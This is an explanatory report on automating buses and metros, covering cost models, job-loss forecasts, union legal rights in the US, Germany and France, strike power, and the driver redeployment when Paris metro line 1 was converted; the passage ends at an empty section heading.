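A bus without a driver may also collect less in fares. *5 insights on Automated transport*, by the consultancy Rebel Group, assumes one remote operator per five buses and suggests that 5 to 15 per cent more passengers might not pay. Rebel Group considers a revenue loss of up to 10 per cent realistic. If fares cover half the costs, a 10 per cent loss equals 5 per cent of costs. This is minor compared with a saving of 30 per cent, but it would cancel a third of the 15 per cent saving in the French model's favourable case.

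### More frequent and smaller buses

Operators use large buses partly to spread one driver's wage over many passengers. Tirachini and Antoniou estimate that in Munich the driver accounts for around 80 per cent of the cost of running a car and 30 to 36 per cent of the cost of running an articulated bus. Removing the driver therefore makes smaller vehicles more attractive.

The model looks for the service that minimises the operator's costs plus the value of passengers' time. Its main trade-off is between passengers' waiting cost, which falls with frequency *f* as *A/f*, and the part of vehicle cost that doesn't depend on vehicle size. This part is mostly the driver, and it grows with the number of vehicles as *B × f*. The sum *A/f + Bf* is lowest when *f* = √(*A/B*). If automation cuts *B* to a fraction α of its old value, the best frequency rises by a factor of 1/√α and the best vehicle size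 shrinks to √α of its old value.

With no driving cost left in Munich, α is 0.20, so the best service would run 2.2 times as often with vehicles 45 per cent of the old size. If each supervisor oversees four vehicles and earns the same as a driver, a quarter of the driving cost remains and the frequency rises by 56 per cent. The operator then needs 39 supervisors for every 100 drivers it had. That is more than in the fixed-budget example, but most of the driving posts still disappear, even though the service is optimised for passengers as well as the operator. Extra vehicles also create work in depots, though a small vehicle takes less cleaning than a large one.

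Automation changes the optimal fare less than the optimal frequency. In Munich, the optimal fare falls by 15 to 31 per cent if the whole driving cost disappears, but by only 1 to 9 per cent if half of it remains. The optimal subsidy per trip also falls. Total subsidy may not fall, because better service attracts more passengers, an effect Tirachini and Antoniou excluded by holding the number of passengers fixed. Any promise that automation will save taxpayers money should therefore be based on forecasts of both ridership and costs.

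All of these benefits can disappear if automated buses are slow. If they drive so cautiously that a route takes twice as long, the operator needs twice as many vehicles to keep the same frequency. If half the driving cost also remains, the best frequency in Munich falls and the best fare rises by 51 to 79 per cent, so passengers would be better off with a driver. If 30 per cent of the driving cost remains, automation stops improving frequency in Munich only when running times more than double, but in Santiago a 60 per cent increase is enough.

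Automation has different costs and savings on metros. One driver's wage is already spread across hundreds of passengers, and converting an old line means paying for new signalling and often platform doors, as on line 1 in Paris.

### Forecasts of job losses

The cost models don't predict when operators will remove drivers or how many people will lose work. Economists have mostly tried to answer these questions by looking at the skills a job needs.

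About 13 per cent of transport workers were in jobs at high risk of automation, compared with 10 per cent of all workers, according to a 2023 study that the International Transport Forum published with the OECD. OECD researchers had asked experts to rate how easily machines could replicate 100 skills and abilities, and matched the ratings to occupations in 25 countries. They counted a job as high-risk if machines could replicate more than a quarter of its important skills. The share of transport workers in such jobs was above 15 per cent in countries including France, Belgium and Austria, and below 10 per cent in Sweden, Finland and Switzerland.

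On the study's risk scale from 1 to 5, rail transport workers, who include metro and tram drivers, scored 2.65, the highest in urban transport. Transport planners and similar professions had the lowest score, 2.03. Maintenance jobs scored 2.52, almost the same as jobs in operations. Depots therefore may not be able to keep taking on drivers indefinitely, since the growth of maintenance work in the example assumes that its methods stay the same.

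The ratings measure what machines could do. They leave out whether anybody will pay for the machines, whether a regulator will allow them and how a union will respond. A metro driver's score is the same whether the city is planning a driverless line or has no money for one. The ratings are therefore not a forecast that 13 per cent of transport workers will lose their jobs.

Other estimates vary widely. *Just technology transition* (Pronello and Fedeli, 2025) cites European Commission research from 2019 that classed 50.9 per cent of transport jobs as automatable, and an OECD-commissioned estimate that only 9 per cent of jobs in general are at high risk of automation. Much of the gap between such studies arises because some assess whole occupations while others assess the tasks of individual workers. The second method gives lower figures because most people do some tasks that machines can't.

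Pronello and Fedeli found no clear evidence that automation or digital technology has reduced employment overall. They also cite research that job losses tend to follow investment after four or five years, so the absence of losses soon after a new system opens is weak evidence that none will follow. Their review includes scenarios in which fully automated (level 5) vehicles take at least 25 years to dominate the market, but a city can remove bus drivers with level 4 vehicles, so it needn't wait that long.

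The US Department of Transportation studied bus drivers and long-haul truckers in a joint report to Congress in 2021. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA driverless truck message stokes workforce fear*, the department called the timeline for level 4 and 5 vehicles highly uncertain and did not treat widespread adoption as imminent. It expected the greatest effect on long-haul truckers, particularly those at firms that carry other companies' goods. Waymo's growth since then makes that caution about timing look dated for taxis, but much less so for full-size buses.

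A companion study covered only trucking. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *With Baseline Investment in the For-Hire Industry Projected To Reach $203 Billion* (2021) describes how economists entered savings on labour and fuel into a model of the whole American economy and compared the result with a future without automation. FreightWaves reported their conclusion that truck drivers would not face significant job losses unless adoption is fast. FleetOwner quotes an estimate that productivity gains from automated transport would raise earnings by $203 a year for every American worker if adoption is slow and $267 if it is fast. Faster adoption would therefore be slightly better for workers as a whole but much worse for drivers.

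The economist James Bessen, whose work the International Transport Forum cites, found that employment in major industries often rises when they automate, because lower costs bring lower prices and customers buy more, though the increase may be temporary. Public transport fits this pattern poorly, since a public authority usually sets the fares and the timetable. Lower costs create more work only if the authority chooses to expand service, and in the worked example a third of the posts are lost even if the whole saving is spent on service.

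Evidence from several industries suggests that automation is likely to reduce jobs mainly through slower hiring. The International Transport Forum reports that employment in OECD countries has grown more slowly in occupations at high risk of automation, without an overall fall, possibly because firms don't replace people who retire or resign. In OECD case studies of artificial intelligence in finance and manufacturing, hiring slowed but few people lost their jobs, because companies usually moved workers to other tasks or kept them until they left.

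### No job losses found at automated metros

Consultants commissioned jointly by ETF and UITP, which represent unions and employers in European public transport respectively, identified no job losses from automated metros at the operators they investigated.

The consultants gathered about 200 examples of digital change from 150 operators in 22 countries, using company websites, trade journals and similar sources. They also sent a questionnaire to both sides and received replies from companies in 15 countries. They carried out more than 30 interviews and held four workshops between October 2019 and March 2020. The examples range from ticketing apps to remote fault diagnosis, and only some concern metros.

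It is still useful evidence, because trade unions took part in the study and had good reason to report dismissals. Some participants also said that ticket machines and travel cards had eliminated jobs, mainly among low-qualified workers, most of them women. Since the study recorded those losses, it would probably have recorded mass dismissals of metro drivers too.

But the finding depends heavily on whether a line is new or converted. According to ETF, driverless operation is common on entirely new lines, while conversions are expensive and rare. A new line has no drivers to dismiss. If the 30-train line in the earlier staffing example opened without drivers, the count of job losses would be zero, although a conventional line would have employed 208 drivers. The city might have built a shorter line or run fewer trains if it had to pay those drivers, so the true loss is somewhere between zero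 and 208 jobs and cannot be measured by counting dismissals.

Companies and unions in Finland, Denmark and Germany told the researchers that operators were recruiting drivers as public transport expanded. In Copenhagen, the driverless metro led to the closure of some bus lines, but nobody became redundant because the city was short of bus drivers. A driverless metro can therefore remove driving posts at a bus company, an effect that does not appear in the metro's own staff figures.

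At operators where work changed, several jobs merged into one. Madrid's metro replaced four station functions with a single station supervisor job, and in Hungary and France former drivers moved into supervising the automated system. ETF treats this as a change in job profiles rather than a replacement of workers, which is accurate for the people who moved. However, the mergers may have left fewer vacancies for people who would have applied for the old jobs years later.

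The consultants left open whether automated metros will make drivers redundant in the long term. Their evidence supports only the claim that operators in growing networks with few spare drivers introduced driverless trains without dismissing staff. To learn whether automation reduced employment, researchers would need to compare posts per train-hour over many years and count the vacancies that operators abolished.

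### How far a driver shortage helps

Drivers have remained scarce since that study. In *EURES Report on labour shortages and surpluses 2024*, Carta, Casamassima and colleagues (2025) report shortages of bus and tram drivers in 18 European countries and surpluses in Greece, Spain, Finland and Austria. Bus and coach companies had 105,000 unfilled driving jobs in 2023, equal to 10 per cent of the workforce and 54 per cent more than in 2021, and the number is forecast to exceed 275,000 by 2028. These totals include long-distance coaches and come from IRU, the road transport operators' association, which has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

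The industry worldwide will have to replace nearly a quarter of its workforce by 2033, mainly because workers are retiring. *The Road Ahead* (Mejia Dorantes and Allen, 2025) describes routes in Europe that operators have already cancelled at night and at weekends for lack of drivers.

In these conditions, automation can restore a timetable without job losses. Suppose a network needs 100 drivers and has 90. If it automates one-eighth of its service, with one supervisor for every five automated buses, it needs 87.5 drivers and 2.5 supervisors, which equals its current staff of 90. It can then run every bus, as long as a few drivers retrain as supervisors.

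Once one-eighth of the service is automated, further automation removes the need for current staff, unless the network grows or they choose to leave. If vacancies rose to a quarter of posts, the limit would be about 31 per cent of the service. A shortage therefore justifies automating only part of a bus network, and its size roughly indicates how much. An employer who cites a shortage to justify automation should be willing to publish the number of vacancies each year and slow automation when it falls.

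The argument also depends on the place and the type of driver. Austria reported a national surplus of bus and tram drivers, yet Carta and colleagues list it among the countries where operators have discontinued lines for lack of staff. A national surplus doesn't guarantee enough drivers in every region or on every shift. Among car, taxi and van drivers, unlike bus and tram drivers, surpluses are more common than shortages, with 14 countries reporting a surplus and nine a shortage. Robotaxi companies can therefore rarely claim to be filling vacancies, and their arrival could reduce the earnings of drivers who stay.

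Driver shortages can also end without automation. In land transport, 52 per cent of workers work at weekends, compared with 22 per cent across the economy. Carta and colleagues link recruitment problems to long hours, insecure contracts and low pay. Better rosters or higher wages might bring drivers back. Service cuts would reduce the number of drivers needed, as happened in Spain when coach work collapsed during the pandemic and drivers left for other industries.

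The prospect of automation could prolong the driver shortage used to justify it. A 25-year-old who expects driverless buses within fifteen years has a good reason to choose another trade, but the operator still needs drivers in the meantime. A credible promise of work after automation may therefore be as useful to an employer trying to recruit as it is to current drivers.

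## What gives unions a say: legal rights and bargaining power

Drivers can hold an employer to a promise of work after automation by using their legal rights to notice, consultation and bargaining, or by stopping the service. In the United States, Germany and France, the law usually gives employees' representatives a right to be heard before an operator automates, but seldom a right to block the change. Self-employed taxi drivers have none of these rights.

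| | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who represents the drivers | The union | Works council, plus the union for collective agreements | Elected committee, plus unions for company agreements |
| What triggers their rights | A change in working conditions, or a federal grant | Planning of new technology, or a major operational change | A project that brings in new technology or changes working conditions |
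| Can they forbid automation? | Only under a clause in their contract | No | No |
| What they can insist on | Protection for workers harmed by a federally funded project | A social plan | Full consultation |
| How a deadlock ends | Labor Department or arbitrator | Conciliation board | The employer decides |

### The American duty to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act covers private employers, including contractors that run buses for a city. Public transit agencies come under state law, which varies widely. *Labor Concerns Should Not Deter Deployment of AV Bus Tech* (Greco, 2019) warns transit employers that even partial automation may be a "mandatory" subject of bargaining under the federal act. Greco is a lawyer who represents employers, so he has no reason to exaggerate the duty to bargain in the unions' favour.

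On a mandatory subject of bargaining, an employer can't impose a change until it has reached an agreement or bargained in good faith to a deadlock. After a deadlock, it can carry out its last offer. Even where the law lets an employer make a decision alone, it normally has to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay and transfers. The duty to bargain therefore gives a union time and information, but the union can veto a change only if it has already won that right in its contract, as a union in Columbus, Ohio, did.

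The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 96* (2023) requires a public agency to notify the union in writing at least ten months before it asks for bids for autonomous vehicle technology that would eliminate jobs or job functions. If the union promptly asks to bargain, bargaining starts within 30 days, which leaves about nine months before the agency asks for bids. The two sides may bargain over how to develop and introduce the technology, a transition plan for affected workers, and training for the new jobs.

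The law doesn't require any agreement. It also may not cover some projects at the stage when a union could influence them most. An agency buying a few automated buses for a trial with safety operators could argue that it doesn't have to give notice because the purchase eliminates no jobs.

### Section 13(c): federal money with conditions

The stronger American protection comes from the law on transit grants. In 1964, cities were taking over failing private bus and rail companies, and workers risked losing their bargaining rights when they became public employees. Congress wrote Section 13(c) to win the union support it needed to pass the Urban Mass Transportation Act, according to the Reason Foundation's *An outdated federal law prevents transit automation*. The provision now has a different number in the federal code, but people in the industry still call it Section 13(c).

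*49 U.S.C. 5333(b)*, as reproduced by the Department of Labor, makes most federal transit grants conditional on arrangements that the Secretary of Labor considers "fair and equitable". These must preserve rights under existing collective agreements, including pensions, and allow collective bargaining to continue. They must also keep individual employees' positions from worsening, give laid-off workers priority for rehiring, provide paid training, and guarantee work to employees of transit systems that an agency acquires.

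The Federal Transit Administration's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) confirm that these requirements affect an agency's ability to change staffing when it adopts automated buses. The Department of Labor's *Public Transit Employee Protections* sets out the five-step procedure.

1. An agency applies for a grant. The Labor Department sends the application and a set of proposed protections to the agency and to unions in its service area. It normally reuses terms that it certified for earlier grants, or else applies a standard text from 2011.
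2. Both sides have 15 days to object. An objection counts only if it raises material issues that may call for different protections, or a change in the law or the facts that may materially affect employees.
3. If the department accepts an objection, the parties negotiate for up to 30 days over the issues it defines.
4. If they fail to agree, the department can issue an interim certification. This releases the money, provided that nobody does anything about the disputed issues that would harm employees irreparably. The department then sets the final terms within 60 days.
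5. The Federal Transit Administration writes the certified protections into the grant contract.

The department certifies grants for routine replacements without consulting the unions. An agency could hardly use this exception for buses that let it remove drivers.

Once the agency receives the money, the protections govern how it uses it. Many agencies use the Department of Labor's *Model Agreement*, which the operators' association and national unions negotiated in 1975. It requires 60 days' written notice of any change resulting from the project that may lead to employees being dismissed or displaced, or to the workforce being rearranged. If negotiations produce no agreement within 20 days, the dispute can go to arbitration, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employee Protections Under the Federal Transit Act* (2019), a law firm's guide for employers.

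A worker who moves to a worse-paid job receives a displacement allowance that makes up the difference, and one who loses their job receives a monthly dismissal allowance. Either can last as long as the worker's previous service, up to six years, according to an archived Department of Labor guide. As an illustration, a driver who earned $6,000 a month and moves to a job paying $5,000 would receive a total of $48,000 after four years' service, or $72,000 after twenty. The driver's pay would drop when the allowance ended.

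If the agency doesn't comply, a union usually takes its claim to private arbitration, and state courts can enforce the arbitrator's decision. The claimant has to connect the harm to the federally funded project. An agency that paid for automation entirely with local money would avoid these particular protections, though few big American systems could afford that.

### Whether Section 13(c) blocks automation

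In *Close America's Transit Automation Gap*, the American think tank IFP argues that unions can block automation in practice, though it does not claim they have a formal veto. No older American metro has removed its onboard staff, although trains on BART, in the San Francisco Bay Area, have run under automatic control since 1972. Honolulu opened a fully driverless railway in 2023, but it had no existing drivers to protect. IFP argues that delay hurts the transit agency, which needs its federal grant, but not the union. Agencies also can't predict which worker protections will satisfy the Department of Labor, so they avoid proposing changes that might start a dispute.

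The only automation case IFP describes is Miami's Metromover, a driverless city-centre line that replaced some bus routes in 1986. The Section 13(c) agreement guaranteed the displaced bus drivers jobs on the new system as technicians or station monitors. Nobody was laid off, but a county review in 2001 found that the line had more staff than its size justified, which contributed to an unusually high cost per passenger.

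Very few disputes reach a formal ruling. The Department of Labor's *Transit Employee Protection Certification Determinations* (2023) lists 17 contested cases between 2011 and 2023, while the department certified about 24,500 grants over the same period. Nine of the 17 concern a California pension law, and none of the case titles mentions automation. The list is consistent with IFP's theory that agencies give up before they apply, but also with agencies having other reasons not to automate.

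They have other reasons, including the cost of converting an old line. London has no equivalent of Section 13(c) and has not converted an Underground line either. IFP also leaves out interim certification, which limits how long an objection can delay funding. Section 13(c) probably adds to the cost and risk of conversion in the United States, but the absence of conversions doesn't prove that it is the main obstacle.

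IFP's complaint about unpredictability has better support. After California reduced pensions for new public employees, the Labor Department refused to certify transit grants in 2013 and 2015. A federal court found both decisions "arbitrary and capricious," according to Railway Age's *Biden Administration Sides With Labor*, and in 2019 the department reversed its position. In October 2021 it returned to its original position and announced that it would deny all future federal transit money to local agencies in California, according to the court's order in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. United States Dep't of Labor* (E.D. Cal. 2022). The court again rejected the department's position, IFP reports, nearly a decade after the dispute began. An agency planning a multi-year conversion has good reason to worry about such reversals.

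The same rule protects unions where state law works against them. Florida law lets the state revoke the certification of a union that fails to meet membership and registration requirements. But a transit agency can seek a waiver if Section 13(c) puts its federal money at risk, according to a Department of Labor (2025) document on objections by Florida unions.

IFP wants Congress to replace case-by-case certification with a fixed list of protections, such as severance pay, retraining and priority for other jobs, and a deadline of perhaps 180 days. American transport unions instead want to keep drivers aboard however far the technology develops, and to use a mileage fee on automated transit vehicles to support affected workers, according to SMART's *Transportation labor announces eight key policies to promote safety*. A fixed list could make individual drivers' protections clearer than they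 are now, but their union could no longer hold up a grant to win anything beyond the list.

### Germany: the works council and the social plan

The Works Constitution Act covers German operators that are private-law companies, including those owned by a city. These operators must tell the works council about planned technical systems and working methods early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Since 2021, the act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess artificial intelligence, and the employer pays for the expert.

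The council has a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which the employer can't introduce without the council's consent. A German operator would therefore need an agreement with its works council before tracking mobile staff as Barcelona's control centre does. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote.

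In companies with more than 20 employees, automation on the scale of a metro conversion would normally also count as an "operational change". This leads to two negotiations. One is over a reconciliation of interests, which settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The other is over a social plan, which compensates employees for their losses through severance pay, moving costs, wage supplements or retraining.

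German law leaves the decision to automate with management, but it can force an unwilling employer to accept a social plan and pay for the consequences. If talks over the reconciliation of interests fail before the conciliation board, the employer can go ahead, though an employer that skips these talks may have to compensate people it dismisses. If talks over the social plan fail, the board can impose one after weighing the employees' needs against what the company can afford.

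The employer then has to deal with each employee individually. It needs the council's consent to transfer a driver to a substantially different job, though the council can refuse only on grounds listed in the act, and a labour court can overrule a refusal. It must also consult the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

A social plan can compensate employees only for losses they suffer. If an operator waits for drivers to retire instead of dismissing them, there may be little to compensate, even though the posts disappear. Unions can seek a collective agreement on staffing or job security to address this. Unlike works councils, unions can call strikes, and the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2007 that they may strike for a collective agreement containing the kind of compensation found in a social plan. While an agreement is in force, however, the union may not strike over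 matters the agreement settles.

Some operators fall outside the act. Berlin's BVG is a public-law body, so its employees elect a staff council with rights under state law. A union therefore has to check the operator's legal form before telling members what they can insist on.

### France: consultation and company agreements

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected social and economic committee (CSE) before introducing new technology or making a major change to working conditions. The committee receives written information, asks questions and gives an opinion. It can appoint an expert to study the effects on jobs and health. The employer normally pays 80 per cent of the expert's fee and the committee pays the rest.

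Unless an agreement sets another timetable, the committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. Larger companies may have to consult committees at several sites, which can extend the period to three months. If the committee gives no opinion by the deadline, its silence counts as a negative opinion. The employer can proceed even if the opinion is negative.

The committee's real power is over timing, because a court can suspend a project if the employer starts it before the consultation ends. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools that had begun before its committee had given an opinion. Even a short suspension could cost a metro operator a lot of money if it has already booked engineers and track closures.

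Job guarantees and pay are negotiated separately with the unions. A company agreement is valid if the unions that sign it won more than half of the votes cast for representative unions at the last workplace election. If they won less than that but more than 30 per cent, they can ask for a vote of the employees instead. One union therefore can't block an agreement that the others accept. According to IFP, RATP went ahead with automating line 1 in Paris although the CGT, one of its most militant unions, had refused to sign.

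A French agreement also gives the employer less protection against strikes than a German one, because the constitution gives the right to strike to each employee and a union can't sign it away. In public transport, unions must give five days' notice of a strike, and drivers and other essential staff must tell the employer individually 48 hours ahead if they intend to join. These rules let the operator plan a reduced timetable, but they don't require anyone to work during the strike.

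### European texts that bind nobody

European employers' organisations and unions have also agreed on how companies should handle such changes. The main text is the framework agreement on digitalisation that the general employers' bodies and the European Trade Union Confederation signed in June 2020. It proposes five stages:

1. joint exploration and preparation;
2. joint mapping and analysis;
3. a joint overview of the situation and adoption of strategies;
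4. adoption of measures;
5. regular joint monitoring and evaluation.

Under this sequence, employees' representatives help define the problem before anyone chooses a solution. A transport operator that followed it would discuss which lines to automate, and what would happen to their drivers, before ordering any equipment, but the sequence cannot be enforced in court.

On 18 March 2021, ETF and UITP adapted these ideas to urban public transport in joint recommendations. These call for employees and their representatives to participate actively from the start, for job security, and for joint studies of the effects on employment. Employers should generally pay for training, although both sides also want public money for it. The recommendations list "a share of productivity gains" among the ways workers could benefit, but give no figure for it. A company could give a large raise to a few remaining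 supervisors, as in the worked example for buses, and claim to have shared the gains while passing on very little of them.

The two organisations promised to survey their members after one year and to draft a report after three, in 2024. It is unclear whether they did either. When their representatives met in September 2023, the agenda included staff shortages, clean buses and European recovery funds, but not the recommendations, according to the European Commission's *UPT Working Group Minutes* (2023). This omission suggests that the follow-up was not a high priority, but doesn't show that it never happened.

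That November, the European Commission issued its own recommendation, *Commission Recommendation on means to address the impact of automation and digitalisation* (2023), which the EU's Official Journal published as Recommendation 2024/236. It contains 22 points, none of which requires a government or a company to report on what it has done. The Commission invites unions and employers to add automation clauses to their collective agreements and asks employers to draw up plans for managing change in close collaboration with workers' representatives. The recommendation also cites an earlier Commission study in which unions and national public bodies seemed to prepare for automation more than employers did.

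These texts are most useful to a union whose employer belongs to UITP, because its negotiators can point out that the employer's own association endorsed early involvement and employer-funded training. A 2002 EU directive sets a binding minimum by requiring companies above a certain size to inform and consult employees on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, but it leaves the final decision to the employer.

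### Strike power before and after conversion

A conventional metro can't run without drivers, so a strike by drivers alone can close a network. Automating a line removes that power. The CGT gave this as a reason for refusing the line 1 agreement. According to IFP, the union's leaders argued that management wanted automation partly to weaken strikes.

The Paris pension strikes support the CGT's point about the effect of automation, whatever management's motives. On 5 December 2019, the first day of a strike that disrupted the city for more than six weeks, RATP closed 11 of its 16 metro lines. The two driverless lines, 1 and 14, ran normally. They did so again on the main strike days in early 2023, while drivers' absences disrupted most of the network. RATP warned of heavy crowding on both lines.

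The drivers were striking against the government's pension plans, so these events do not show how a dispute over automation would end. They do show that a driverless line can carry hundreds of thousands of people a day during a drivers' strike. The drivers still had considerable power, because the two driverless lines could not replace the other fourteen, and the 2019 strike caused severe disruption for weeks. Each further conversion reduces the effect of a strike, even for drivers on lines that have not been automated.

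The operator depends on its drivers more than usual during the conversion. Work on line 1 began in 2007 and finished in 2012, and for most of that time drivers had to keep passenger service running around tests and construction. The operator had also committed large sums to trains, signalling and platform doors, which would bring no savings until the line could run without drivers, so a strike then would have been particularly costly.

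Both the union and the operator have a reason to settle before conversion starts. An operator that expects the union to hold back its demands until the work is half finished will want an agreement before it places the main orders, or may drop the project. Waiting is risky for the drivers too, because once the last manually driven train leaves the line, they can no longer stop service there if management breaks a promise on pay. The union therefore needs the terms in a contract that a court or arbitrator can enforce years later.

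This reasoning applies less well in the United States, where most states restrict or prohibit public transit strikes. American unions rely more on their contracts and on Section 13(c), which helps explain why they defend that section so firmly. Their best opportunity to bargain comes before the Labor Department certifies the grant.

### Other staff who can stop a driverless line

Automated lines still depend on people who can strike. A two-day strike in November 2015 closed the whole of London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains carry attendants instead of drivers. In Vancouver, where trains need no staff aboard, the union for SkyTrain's attendants, controllers and technicians called a three-day strike in December 2019 that would have closed two of the three lines. The union and the employer reached a deal hours before it was due to begin.

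The Vancouver dispute suggests that a union can keep much of its power if it organises the whole workforce. But if the operator classes the new control-centre jobs as management, or a contractor fills them with staff abroad, the union may not represent those workers, and a strike by its remaining members may have little effect.

Having few controllers both helps and hurts a union in a strike. A strike by the 21 supervisors in the earlier staffing example needs far fewer people's support than a strike by the drivers they replaced, and their skills are hard to replace quickly. But the operator needs only three qualified managers per shift to keep the line open, whereas it could never find enough managers to drive 30 trains. Lines 1 and 14 could run during the pension strikes only because enough controllers, or people qualified to replace them, were at work.

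A strike by maintenance workers puts pressure on an operator more slowly than a strike by drivers. Trains can usually keep running until faults accumulate or inspections fall due, so technicians lose more pay than drivers would before passengers notice.

Drivers also have more bargaining power where they are scarce, as in much of Europe. They can resign and soon find other work, which puts pressure on employers even where strikes are illegal. An operator planning to automate needs enough drivers until the last day of manual operation, even though they know their jobs are ending. It may have to offer job guarantees or bonuses to stop them leaving early.

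A long shortage can also weaken drivers' position. The European Commission expects that a lack of workers may accelerate automation, and vacancies elsewhere in the company make it easier for the operator to promise redeployment. Drivers can demand the most when the operator will need them for several more years and cannot yet replace them.

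## Converting existing metro lines: Paris and other cities

When the Paris operator RATP began converting line 1, it already had an example of what could replace drivers' jobs, but it still depended on one of the strongest groups of drivers in Europe. *Le voyageur, l'électricité et le conducteur* (Foot, 1991) describes how metro drivers had their own union and earned as much as the first grade of supervisors, who ranked above them. The drivers kept that position after automatic driving had taken over much of their skilled work, partly because their strikes still stopped the trains.

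### The new jobs on line 14

Line 14 had no drivers to displace, but RATP still worried about how drivers on other lines would react. It invited them to apply to become operations supervisors, who run the trains from the control centre and manage the station staff. The new job moved them from an operator's grade to a supervisory one. Dunant (2008), in *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, calls this the decision that led metro staff to accept an automatic line. Dunant was the line's director, so he had reason to judge the decision favourably. He also reports that engineers had struggled to get the trains running smoothly in tests, and that the former drivers solved most of the problems within days.

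Supervisors alternate between several days in the control centre and several days out on the line. If a train breaks down, the nearest supervisor goes through the tunnel and drives it manually, which earned them the nickname "galopeurs" (gallopers). The rotation relieves the boredom of watching a system that mostly runs itself outside rush hours. It also roughly doubles the number of posts. The line had about 45 supervisors, while the control centre alone would need 20 to 25.

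In *La mise en service de Meteor* (2002), Joseph, Thiéry and colleagues found that passengers were five times as likely to meet a mobile team on line 14 as elsewhere on the network. They also report that staff joined the line for a fixed period, which according to Dunant was two to three years for former drivers. Operating staff then returned to their original lines. Some of their coworkers saw line 14 as elitist and better funded than the rest of the metro. RATP had thus shown that it could offer attractive work to a few dozen volunteers, but line 1 had about 300 drivers, and automation would leave them no driving jobs there to return to.

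### What RATP and the unions signed, and when

RATP started explaining its modernisation plans to staff and unions in 2002, a year before it began studying whether it could automate an existing line. Churchill (2012), who directed the project, reports in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that the campaign reached more than 3,600 operating staff. Martinet (2006), in *La automatización de la línea 1 del Metro de París*, counted more than 160 meetings with 2,500 employees.

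The table combines dates from Churchill, Martinet and Île-de-France Mobilités' *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012).

| Date | Project | Agreements with unions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | RATP's board approves the project | |
| July 2004 | | Framework on career paths and new job profiles |
| December 2004 | The regional transport authority approves it | |
| October–November 2005 | RATP signs the main contracts | |
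| September 2007 | Heavy construction starts | |
| December 2007 | | One agreement on the organisation of trains and stations, another on driving jobs |
| November 2011 | Driverless trains start carrying passengers | |

In their presentation *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*, Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012) from RATP's programme team wrote that the scheme was decided "only if and only when social issues were solved". They date the transport authority's approval to 2005 rather than December 2004.

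Whichever date is used, the statement is only partly right. RATP had a framework agreement before it ordered any equipment and before the authority approved the project. But it signed the agreement on driving jobs two years after placing the main orders and three months after heavy construction started. By then the drivers could still bargain over their terms but could no longer expect to stop the project.

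Even then the CGT refused to sign. Promises about jobs could not answer its objection that automation would weaken strikes.

By February 2012, RATP counted three agreements and two amendments, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a presentation by the line's management. Under Martinet's timetable, the first driverless train was to run in October 2009 and the whole line was to be automated by December 2010, but RATP reached both milestones about two years late. The delay may explain some of the amendments, since any arrangement for moving drivers depended on when the new trains arrived.

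The programme team also included former operating staff, and staff working on line 1 had representatives at each stage. RATP used their knowledge to work out everything drivers did, because the automatic system had to perform every safety task at least as well as a driver.

### Running both kinds of train together

RATP converted the line without a long closure. Its contractors first installed platform doors at night while drivers ran the normal service. From 3 November 2011, driverless trains were introduced a few at a time, and by mid-February 2012 the line had 18 of the 45 it needed. RATP planned to run only driverless trains at night from March, at weekends from July and at all times from December. The drivers were to move to other parts of the network at the same pace.

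Mixed running created new dangers for staff. Drivers had to walk to their trains across sidings where other trains moved by themselves. RATP divided the areas around the terminuses into green zones, where people could walk, and red zones, where they could not. It revised the rules as more driverless trains arrived. Staff also feared that a train would start by itself before its safety tests were complete, which Fourtune and colleagues call "mad train syndrom". Managers had to convince them that this would not happen.

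Line 14 had six months of trial running before it opened, but Line 1 had only the equivalent of one day, and its faults appeared in service on the busiest line in the network. In November 2011, Line 1 achieved 79 per cent of its planned peak-hour train movements, rising to 91 per cent in late January. Staff had to work around the faults until suppliers corrected the software, and the line's management acknowledged that this could cause organisational "or even social" tensions. RATP still relied on the goodwill of staff every day, even though the agreements had settled what would happen to the drivers.

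Training for the new work took 144 days for new operations supervisors and 111 for experienced ones. For 42 new supervisors, that comes to about 6,000 days, or nearly 30 working years at 210 days a year. An operator that copies the line 1 model therefore has to pay many of its future supervisors long before their work starts saving money.

### Where the drivers went

Dunant expected line 1 to need about 60 supervisors in place of roughly 300 drivers, with some drivers taking those posts and the others moving to other lines. In February 2012, line 1's management reported 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants in the new jobs. Even if former drivers had filled all 58 posts, about 240 drivers would still have needed work elsewhere. RATP had 14 other metro lines with drivers at the time, so each would have had to take about 17 on average.

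The same report calls the line's staffing "atypical" because 95 per cent of its drivers had qualified recently. It does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that experienced drivers moved to other lines early and RATP replaced them with new drivers who expected to move on. New drivers have less to lose from a transfer because they have had little time to build up seniority or settle into a preferred shift. RATP Dev's *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique* describes one possible strategy for a conversion as using young recruits, who are more flexible. The alternative is to keep experienced drivers, who are better at handling a difficult transition and can pass on their knowledge.

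If this reading is right, the 95 per cent figure changes what can be concluded from the last stage of the conversion. Most of the people who left line 1 in 2012 had not spent their careers there. The harder redeployment happened earlier and more quietly, as established drivers moved into vacancies elsewhere.

Drivers who changed lines kept the same occupation, so RATP probably had little need to protect their pay. Those promoted to supervisor moved up a grade, but they may have earned little more at first if the equal pay that Foot described in 1991 still applied. The agreements' pay terms are not public. All these figures come from management and date from before the last driver had left, so they show a credible plan for avoiding dismissals but not where all 300 people ended up.

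RATP had managed similar changes before, abolishing the jobs of bus conductors, metro ticket punchers and train guards while its workforce grew from about 30,000 to 45,000. According to Dunant, these changes did not leave the affected staff in difficulty because the network and its services were expanding. For line 1, too, he relied on RATP running more trains elsewhere.

### Whether the conversion paid for itself

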